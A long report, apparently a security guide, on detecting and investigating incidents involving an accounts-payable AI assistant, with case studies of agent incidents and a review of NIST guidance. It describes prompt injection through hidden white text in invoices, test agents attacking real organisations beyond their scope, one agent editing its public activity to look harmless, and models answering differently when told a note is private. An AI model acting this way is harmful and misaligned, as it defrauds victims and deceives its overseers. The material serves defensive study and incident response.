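The assistant will probably resist most hostile invoices, leaving no action to detect. The tester should therefore insert the suspicious action directly, for example by submitting a payment call for a fictitious invoice. The payment should go to an account that the company owns but has not entered in the vendor database, so that the company loses no money if it goes through. One manager should know when the exercise will happen and be able to tell a staged incident from a real one, but the people who respond should not.

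For each incident, the team records when the action took place, when the alarm arrived, and when a person stopped the assistant or otherwise contained the problem. An exercise might produce these invented results:

| Staged incident | Time to an alarm | Time until a person contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account not on file | 2 seconds, with the payment blocked | 25 minutes |
| Login with the decoy password | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
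| Connector contacts an unfamiliar address | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Note containing a false account number | 14 hours | 16 hours |
| Log server stops receiving records | No alarm | Found by the tester after 2 days |

The team took 14 hours to find the note because it checked notes only once a night. The assistant might load the note within minutes, so the check should run before the scaffold stores it. The unfamiliar address quickly set off an alarm, but nobody knew who was allowed to disconnect the connector. The team can solve this by naming a person. It also needs a separate alarm for missing records, on a machine other than the log server.

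The team should repeat the exercise every few months, and after any change to the tools, the detectors or the staff on duty. Ten successes in ten attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent, so the exercises are better for finding broken links between a detector and the people who respond than for estimating recall precisely.

### When an alarm comes too late

A detector that examines a run only after it finishes cannot stop a payment, which can go through within seconds. Abbasi and colleagues measured this kind of detection, so their recall figures give the share of hijacked runs that the detector identified afterwards, not the share of thefts it prevented. This limitation matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending confidential data to a stranger.

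One response is to check actions before they happen. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes a model that examines an agent's run at intervals, stops it before the next step when something looks wrong, and lets the agent return to the step where the error occurred. Going back restores the agent's work but cannot reverse a payment, so the accounts-payable team would need to place the check immediately before the payment call. Hayum and colleagues suggest generating several possible outputs before the agent acts. The system can choose the least suspicious one or, if all of them look suspicious, treat that as a sign of compromise.

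False alarms are more disruptive when the check runs before the action, because each one delays genuine work. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would delay about 20 harmless invoices a day. The account rule is precise enough to block payments by itself, but most classifiers and reviewing models are not.

The company can also make the action reversible for a while. Few invoices have to be paid within minutes, so the scaffold could collect the day's payments and release them at four o'clock. An alarm at noon would come in time to stop a payment, and a false alarm would usually delay a supplier's payment by no more than a day. This is much less practical for an agent that trades shares or controls a machine.

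An alarm raised after an attack has succeeded can still prevent further losses. Suppose a fraudster finds an invoice that gets past every check and sends it once each working day, stealing 4,000 euros each time. The company loses 4,000 euros if it notices on the first day and 80,000 euros if it notices after 20 working days.

Late detection helps least against leaks, because the company cannot get a copied vendor list back. It can warn the vendors and watch for false invoices, but it would do better to limit what the assistant can read. If the scaffold let each run read only the record of the vendor named on the invoice, a hijacked run could leak only that vendor's bank details.

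## How agent security incidents have been discovered and confirmed

In the best-documented agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, the time from the first harmful action to its discovery ranged from a few days to at least six months. Most of these incidents involved agents taking security tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. So much is known about them partly because the people running the tests kept detailed records.

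### Noticed by the operator's monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident through unusual network traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the exercise and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

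Detection took much longer than the response. The agent's Tor traffic set off a general-purpose alarm, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An agent that never used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. People outside AISI had also become suspicious. A maintainer of the project refused the code, and a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment because it looked malicious. Because the agent was using fake identities, neither could easily have known whom to warn.

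AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the remaining nine runs were all Mythos 5's, it acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

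### Found in a later review of logs

Anthropic began searching its records for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked another company. No alarm had prompted the search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

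The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, although in the most serious incident Claude had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious package on the Python package registry PyPI, which automatically removed it about an hour later, but Anthropic did not learn what Claude had done until it read its own transcripts.

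The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, the chance of seeing any of those six runs would have been about 4 per cent. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find rare incidents, even serious ones.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. It relied on a model to go through the records, and left out a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access too. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January.

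It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents such a search would miss.

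Disclosure can also be delayed after an incident is discovered. OpenAI's agents reportedly accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly knew of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

### Noticed by the victim

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI understood what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and describes an intrusion that spread over a weekend. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its machines' security records, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

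At first, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions, in hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from logs on an outside service that the agents had used.

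OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
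- **5 July:** another alert followed the failure of an internal server. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 July:** an alert about unusual use of internal accounts led to a new investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

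Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Detection worked at least partly, since the alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in. The staff who responded understood where the activity came from but not how serious it was. Leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise how significant the messages between agents were, even after the compromise of 5 July.

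Each company needed evidence from the other to confirm the connection. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because it knew an attacker had taken them. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Under a new rule that addresses this problem, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

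There is less independent evidence about the missed warnings than about the attack itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis that, at OpenAI's request, covered only events from 7 to 13 July. It therefore excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and everything OpenAI did after 19 July.

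### Noticed by outside researchers

Outsiders have also attacked deployed agents, for example by adding a destructive prompt to the code of Amazon Q, a coding agent. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July 2025 and began investigating on 23 July, after security researchers reported it.

Researchers can also find a vulnerability before anyone is known to have exploited it. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could make Copilot leak internal information by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

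### How long discovery took

Each delay in the table starts from the first known harmful action. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the range of possible delays.

| Case | Who noticed | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Delay before discovery | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | AISI's monitoring | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days |
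| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's log review | From April 2026 | By 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic, while gathering logs for METR | January 2026 | August | September | 6–8 months | Up to 2 months |
| Australian Medicare portal (reported dates) | OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September, to the government | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
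| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 13–16 July | 16 July | 2–5 days | 0–3 days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, after an alert | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Altered version of Amazon Q | Outside researchers | 17 July 2025 | 23 July | 23 July | 6 days | None |
| EchoLeak | Outside researchers | No known attack | January 2025 | June 2025 | Not applicable | About 5 months |

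The incidents found by live monitoring were discovered within days, while those found by reviewing logs took months. The longer delays show how long an incident can stay hidden when nothing triggers an alert, but they don't prove that monitoring works better, because a log review finds only what monitoring has missed. EchoLeak also took months to disclose, but this was because publishing a vulnerability before the supplier has fixed it would help attackers.

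### Confirming a misdirected payment

Suppose a supplier phones the accounts-payable team on 14 September to ask about an unpaid invoice for 3,200 euros. The accounting software shows that the assistant paid it on 2 September to the account listed in the vendor database. A clerk had changed that account number on 28 August at the assistant's request, so the account rule did not block the payment.

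To prevent more losses, the team should first stop all changes to bank details and hold the day's payments. It should also ask the bank to try to recover the money. To save the evidence, it should then copy the traces of both runs, the original email and PDF, the assistant's notes, the history of the vendor record and the versions of every component. A hash of each file would reveal later changes. The team should also ask the model provider to keep any records it still has.

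Investigators should copy the evidence before anyone deletes the suspicious email or resets the assistant. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI quarantined its test environments as part of its response, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Isolating a machine this way can stop an attack while preserving the evidence on it.

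Next, the team checks what the assistant reported against records the assistant could not have written. The bank statement shows where the money went, and the database history shows who changed the account number. The team can then work backwards through the traces to find where the false number first appeared.

| Possible cause | What the team would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Hijacking | Text from outside tells the assistant to request the false number |
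| Model error | The assistant misread a harmless document or confused two suppliers |
| Out-of-scope action | The assistant went beyond its written authority without an outside instruction |
| Altered connector | The accounting software received a different number from the one the assistant sent |
| Borrowed login | Someone made the change or payment outside any recorded run |
| Clerk's error | The assistant requested the correct number, but the clerk entered another |

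If the PDF contains white text claiming that the supplier has changed banks, while the visible invoice still shows the old account, that would suggest hijacking. If the same claim had appeared in a convincing visible letter, the case would look more like ordinary payment fraud, because forwarding such a request to the clerk is part of the assistant's job.

Asking an assistant why it acted is unlikely to establish the reason. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that possibility in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when told that the answer was a private note. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote.

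The team can test the explanation by replaying the run on a copy of the system with no connection to the bank. It should use the same model version, prompt and tool descriptions, and change one part of the input at a time. These are invented results:

| Input | Replays in which the assistant requested a change |
|---|---|
| The original PDF | 14 of 50 |
| The PDF without the white text | 0 of 50 |
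| The PDF with a different account number in the white text | 13 of 50, all to the new number |

These results are strong evidence that the white text caused the request, because removing it stopped the behaviour and changing it changed the account. One replay would have been inconclusive, and one clean run does not confirm a fix, because an attack may work in only some runs. If an attack works in 5 per cent of runs, the team needs 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of reproducing it at least once.

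A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's runs from shortly before a harmful action, adding a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to attack. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came in between. The accounts-payable team should therefore replay the run from the arrival of the email as well as from just before the request, because a replay that starts late may show only that the assistant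 continues with a decision it has already made.

After confirming the cause, the team has to look for other victims. It can start by searching all its traces for the false account number, the sender's address and the wording of the hidden text. A fraudster can change all three, so the team should also check every past request to change bank details. Three requests a week is about 150 a year, few enough for a clerk to phone each supplier using a number already on file.

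The team should search the assistant's notes separately for payment instructions. For every search, it should record which runs it left out and why, because Anthropic missed its fourth incident by leaving out runs that it wrongly thought had no internet access.

A team that wants a language model to help read the traces should choose and test one before an incident. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

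The final report should record that the assistant made the false request on 28 August, the company lost the money on 2 September and the supplier's call revealed the attack on 14 September, after it had gone unnoticed for 17 days. The report should also say how confident the team is in the cause and which searches it has still to finish, so that the team can warn the supplier, whose mailbox the fraudster may have used, before it has answered every question.

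### Authorised agents and the definition of an incident

This payment is easy to classify as a security incident because of the white text. People disagree more about whether it is a security incident when an agent causes harm using access its owner gave it.

Under NIST's definition, which matches the one in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), an incident must involve a lack of lawful authority or a breach of law or security policy. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 comments on CAISI's request. They report that Anthropic and Microsoft both consider FISMA and SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, a poor fit for cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

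The difficulty is probably in deciding what counts as authority. Whether the split payment is an incident, for example, depends on the wording of the company's security policy. It is an incident if the policy sets the approval limit per invoice, but arguably not if the limit applies to each payment.

Who started suspicious activity can affect how people respond to it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious scanning to the company's own test and let the test continue. They might have reacted differently if an outsider had been responsible. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is developing rules that call for a response to particular behaviour, such as trying to get around a security boundary, regardless of who started the activity.

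Operators and victims can also see the same event differently. Hugging Face had not authorised OpenAI's agents, so it had no reason to debate the point. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, but it still declared a security incident first and investigated the agents' intentions later. That order is sensible because containing the damage does not depend on knowing what a model believed.

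If the accounts-payable team counted every wrong booking as a security incident, it could spend its time investigating typing errors and overlook an attack. It could instead count only actions outside the assistant's written authority and permitted actions that send money or confidential information to the wrong party. It could handle other mistakes as ordinary accounting errors, unless the same mistake kept recurring.

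### Vulnerability reports, bounties and incident databases

A company can learn from flaws and incidents elsewhere before it has its own. The best-established source is the CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. After the Hugging Face attack, Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed to release notes for the package server that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The notes list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Other companies that use the server can update it without knowing anything about the agents.

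CVEs are less useful when the weakness is in the behaviour of a hosted model. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had no update to install. If a model follows hidden text in 2 per cent of invoices, there may be no single line of code to fix, and a new version of the model may only lower the rate. Even so, a report of the weakness would give the accounts-payable team a new attack to test for.

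Several respondents to CAISI want better ways to share this information. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network propose extending MITRE ATLAS and creating an AI vulnerability database modelled on CVE. The Agentic Futures Initiative wants companies to share information through the organisations that many industries already use to exchange security warnings. These are still proposals, so a company cannot yet rely on them to learn of attacks on agents like its own.

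Incident databases collect published accounts of harm from AI systems. They help a team find ideas for its threat model, but many entries depend on news reports or on what the operator chose to disclose. The accounts-payable team would get most use from an entry that described the attacker's route, the agent's permissions and how someone noticed the attack. If the team had only a headline about a misdirected payment, it could not tell which of its controls to check.

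A company can also offer a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report flaws. The rules need to be more detailed for an agent than for ordinary software, because an attack may work only some of the time. The accounts-payable company could give researchers a copy of the assistant with invented data and ask for an invoice that causes a false payment in at least 5 of 50 runs. It should pay once for each distinct weakness, rather than for each rewording of the same attack.

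### Which incidents become public

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and decides to disclose it. Organisations that keep full records and look through them will therefore appear to have more incidents than those that don't. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, notices 8 and publishes 4, while another has 100, notices 5 and publishes 1. Judging by the public record, the first company would appear to have had four times as many incidents as the second, although it had a tenth as many.

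Disclosures can also prompt more disclosures. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, then encouraged other developers to run their own reviews. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 may therefore be partly due to developers searching more. Incidents that affect outsiders are probably also easier to learn about, because the victims can report them. If an assistant bypassed a company's approval rule but still paid every supplier the right amount, nobody outside the company would have a reason to complain.

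Published discovery delays are also likely to be too short on average, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. For example, if an agent caused harm in September 2026 and discovery took as long as it did for Anthropic's fourth incident, the harm would be discovered between March and May 2027.

Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by the number of runs to give a rate. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted less serious actions, including unsuccessful ones. The accounts-payable team can't use either rate to predict how often its own assistant will fail. To estimate that, the team has to divide its confirmed incidents by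 the number of invoices the assistant has processed, and allow for incidents it hasn't found.

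## Comparison with conventional security and the maturity of each method

Companies protected accounting systems against fraud and intrusion long before they connected language models to them, and the accounts-payable team has borrowed most of its methods from that work. But Hayum and colleagues argue that agents differ from traditional software in that developers can't fully specify what an agent will do, trace its failures to a cause, reliably tell whether someone has compromised it, or patch it with confidence.

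The comparison helps a team decide which existing practices to keep. But Hayum and colleagues describe traditional software at its best, and most of what they say about agents applies only to the model. Conventional methods still work on the scaffold, the connector and the vendor database, because these are ordinary programs.

| | Carries over unchanged | Needs adapting | No close counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
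| Specifying behaviour | Tests of the scaffold's rules, such as the payment limit | Tests of the model, which give a failure rate instead of a pass | Tests for whether the program looks for a way around its own limits |
| Tracing causes | Timestamps, version records and protected logs | Traces, which have to keep every text the model read | Repeated replays with one passage of text changed |
| Detecting compromise | Network and host monitoring; checks against the bank statement | Baselines, because an agent's normal behaviour varies more | Review of the reasoning that the program writes before it acts |
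| Patching | Updates to the scaffold, the connector and software packages | Confirming a fix, which takes many runs | Fixes made by rewording instructions in plain language |

### Specifying behaviour

Hayum and colleagues write that developers of traditional software can see its decision boundaries and test them exhaustively. This is true only of very small programs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Traditional software can also give different outputs for the same input, since the result can depend on which of two processes finishes first.

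Programmers need few tests for ordinary code because they can read the rule it follows. If the scaffold sends every payment above 5,000 euros to the clerk, tests at 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 euros and a few malformed amounts cover most of what could go wrong. A tester can't choose boundary cases for the model in the same way, because nobody can write down the rule by which it decides whether a sentence in an invoice is a command. Testers therefore can't generalise as far from a few results with the model as they can with the scaffold.

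Some conventional test methods need a new way to recognise failure. In fuzz testing, a program feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Two US computing research bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association, asked in a joint filing for fuzz testing to be re-evaluated for agents, according to a summary on daily.dev. A hijacked payment assistant doesn't crash but makes a payment that looks like any other, so the tester also needs a program that checks every account number.

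### Tracing causes

A company running an agent can trace some of the causes of an incident. In the example of the misdirected payment, replays showed that white text in the PDF caused the false request, but not why the model obeyed the text in some replays and ignored it in others. Hayum and colleagues conclude that an investigator has no chain of cause and effect to inspect, since an agent's behaviour is spread across billions of parameters, but this is too pessimistic for the company running the agent.

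The company doesn't need that second answer to recover its money or look for other victims, but the model's developer would need it to repair the model. Investigators of conventional systems also encounter faults that appear only under a rare combination of load and timing, and have to reproduce them many times. Once they succeed, though, they can usually identify the code responsible.

### Detecting compromise

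According to Hayum and colleagues, a compromised conventional system typically leaves discrete evidence to inspect, while a compromised agent may produce output that is only subtly wrong. However, many conventional attacks also leave little evidence. An intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password during office hours looks like that employee, and a fraudster who persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details never accesses the computer system.

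Later in the same filing, Hayum and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a trusted agent that has been hijacked can probably be detected, because it may suddenly use more computing power or read data it normally doesn't. Detection depends on the attack, since copying a whole database would stand out but a single false payment would not, whether an agent or a clerk made it.

### Patching

Hayum and colleagues say developers can find a conventional vulnerability line by line, fix it and confirm the fix with a test. This is often true, but a first fix may be incomplete. In December 2021, the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, fixed the Log4Shell flaw and had to release further fixes within days.

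The Log4j maintainers could read their code to look for remaining problems, whereas a model's developer can train on more examples and measure again but can't rule out that some untried wording of an attack still works. Hosted models have the advantage that the provider can update them for every customer at once, while each company using Log4j had to update its own copies.

In conventional security, the closest comparison for the model may be an employee. In their roundup of replies to CAISI's request, Wallsten and Oh Lam note that the telecoms company Ericsson calls agents "new insiders". Clerks also misread invoices and fall for tricks, and companies respond with approval limits, audits, and a rule that the person who changes a supplier's record can't also pay that supplier. None of these controls requires anyone to predict what the clerk will do. The comparison is imperfect because every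 copy of the assistant has the same weaknesses, whereas three clerks may react differently to the same fraudulent letter.

### What respondents told CAISI

CAISI received more than 930 comments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 substantive ones. In NIST AI 800-5, the official summary from May 2026, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that concern about them is holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. They chose to take part, and many sell agents or security products, so their agreement is better evidence of industry opinion than of which methods work.

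The most common position in Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks and not create a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade groups ITI and USTelecom, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all take this view. Among other things, they want NIST to write overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An overlay sets out which controls to apply to a particular kind of system and how. For the accounts-payable assistant, an overlay could turn the general control on least privilege into a specific rule that the connector's key must not allow changes to vendor records. Companies that already audit themselves against SP 800-53 could then add agents to the same audit.

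A second group wants at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. A deterministic layer gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, as the team's account rule does. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, in this group. Some filings cite the success of adaptive attacks on published defences as a reason for wanting such a layer.

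Hayum and colleagues describe a design in which a planning model writes out the steps before it reads any untrusted text, and a second model carries them out with as few tools as possible. In their example, the plan is to read Bob's email, write a reply and send it to Bob. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, but it can supply a false address for Bob, because the second model has to take the address from the email. An invoice could likewise supply a false account number for a payment that the plan allows. A fixed plan therefore needs a separate check on the values taken from untrusted text.

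The software trade group BSA is more doubtful about fixed rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA says that agents' movement between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, and that agents are hard to control with rules because they are unpredictable. Both sides have a point, since fixed rules suit the accounts-payable assistant, but rules strict enough to stop every harmful command would also stop much of a coding agent's ordinary work.

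Respondents also regard monitoring as essential but immature. CSET, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the software company Splunk all say that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Elastic proposes a monitoring centre that would learn each agent's normal behaviour, isolate suspicious agents and undo their actions before the damage spreads. Splunk and Elastic sell monitoring software, but NIST's own work supports the view that monitoring is immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, catalogues gaps and open questions and reports repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents.

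### Disagreement over rules and standards

Trade associations mostly want guidance to stay voluntary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warns that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. TechNet, another technology group, argues that early mandates could lock in today's methods before anyone knows which are best. It points to aviation, where regulators set standards for outcomes and let manufacturers choose their designs.

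The aviation example supports flexible standards well, but it is a weak argument for voluntary ones because aviation safety standards are binding. An outcome standard also needs a measurable outcome. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, researchers at Princeton propose reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for agents in critical infrastructure. For an assistant that handles 500,000 emails a year, the lower figure would allow 500 failures and the higher figure 5. To confirm the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure, or about seven months of the assistant's mail. If the test measured resistance to hijacking, the result would still depend on the attacks in that mail.

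The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants agents to be widely adopted, as TechNet does, but it is less worried about premature rules and puts more weight on fixing unsolved problems in the technology first. In its filing, the institute cites research on models that resist being shut down, and predicts that companies and the public will adopt agents more readily once developers have dealt with deeper problems of security and trustworthiness.

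ACT, an association of app developers, warns that guidance written for the largest technology companies could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't see this as a major problem yet, because the companies lobbying NIST work on many parts of agent systems and none dominates. They worry more about agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one, everyone else would have to adapt to it.

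Wallsten and Oh Lam also doubt that a voluntary standard would stay voluntary in practice. Courts could use it to judge whether a company had been negligent, and insurers or government buyers could demand it. If so, even companies that want only voluntary guidance have a strong interest in the standard's details.

### NIST's overlays and newer guidance

An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's older and newer documents define an agent in almost the same way, although the new term makes the newer titles sound as if they concern more advanced systems. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

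NIST is late in publishing the overlays that many respondents asked for. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In early December 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases. The only overlay material available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, issued in January.

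The overlay outlined in NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already put in place SP 800-53's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. If the agent overlays assume the same, a small company would have a lot of work to do before it could use them.

Guidance on incidents has developed faster. On 16 October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator has set. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the split payment could count as one.

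The three agencies count an action that results from prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, so a payment that a fraudster induced with hidden text would not be a control incident. It could still be a cybersecurity incident under the older definition. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply during an emergency. When a supplier phones about a missing payment, the team doesn't know whether anyone instructed the assistant to misdirect it, and may need days of replays to find out. The team should therefore use one procedure for both kinds of incident at first and classify the incident later.

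TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* includes two further criticisms from the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. He objects that the practices are written for AI laboratories, although none of the known victims was training or testing an agent at the time. He also points out that the practice on monitoring leaves out login and access records, which a hijacked or misbehaving agent doesn't write itself. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but both criticisms apply to the accounts-payable team. The team rents its model, so its best independent evidence is the records from its accounting software and bank.

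Some of the practices still suit a small team. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitoring failures as well as agent misbehaviour. In the accounts-payable team's staged incident, the log server stopped receiving records for two days and nobody noticed. A scaffold that held all payments whenever the log server stopped responding would have limited the damage.

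NIST is also revising its general advice on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting SP 800-61, its incident response guide, into a part on attacks and a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The split would address Anthropic and Microsoft's complaint that the current guide fits badly when an authorised agent causes harm. NIST is also considering whether its log management guidance needs to cover evidence from AI systems.

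In October, NIST staff and a MITRE colleague published ten principles for managing agents' identities, described in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity and limited, temporary access, and should leave records that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. Common terms could eventually reduce the confusion between rival lists of threats.

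### A scale for maturity

Each method needs separate scores for its maturity in research and in practice, because it can be carefully tested but rarely used, or widely used without reliable tests.

| Score | Research maturity | Applied maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arguments or proposals, with no test of how well the method works | Research prototypes or proposals only |
| 1 | Case studies, small trials, or tests mainly by the method's own developers | Guidance or tools that companies can obtain, but little evidence of regular use on agents |
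| 2 | Independent tests with measured results, which vary greatly between systems or attackers | Guidance or tools, and documented regular use on agents by several organisations |
| 3 | Independent tests with error rates that hold on new systems and against adaptive attacks | A settled standard, and regular use by many kinds of organisation |

The research score reflects how well people know a method's effectiveness, so a method that works badly can still score high. Detectors score higher than threat modelling partly because researchers have thoroughly measured how detectors fail.

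Guidance is much easier to find than evidence of use in practice. In April 2026, the non-profit Center for Internet Security published guides to securing language models, agents and MCP connections, written with the security companies Astrix and Cequence. Their press release, published by Zawya as *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, describes the contents but gives no figures on use. Microsoft's *NIST RFI*, a self-assessment of a free toolkit for governing agents, reports that the toolkit's policy enforcement tools are available but its empirical studies of attacks are limited.

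Most documented use comes from AI developers, government institutes and online marketplaces, which have reasons to publish what they do. Ordinary companies that run agents rarely publish this information, so a low applied score can mean either that few companies use a method or that nobody has measured its use. A good survey would describe its sampling method and ask each company when it last tested its agents for hijacking and who wrote the attacks. If it asked only whether the company tests its agents, a company that had run an old benchmark once could answer yes.

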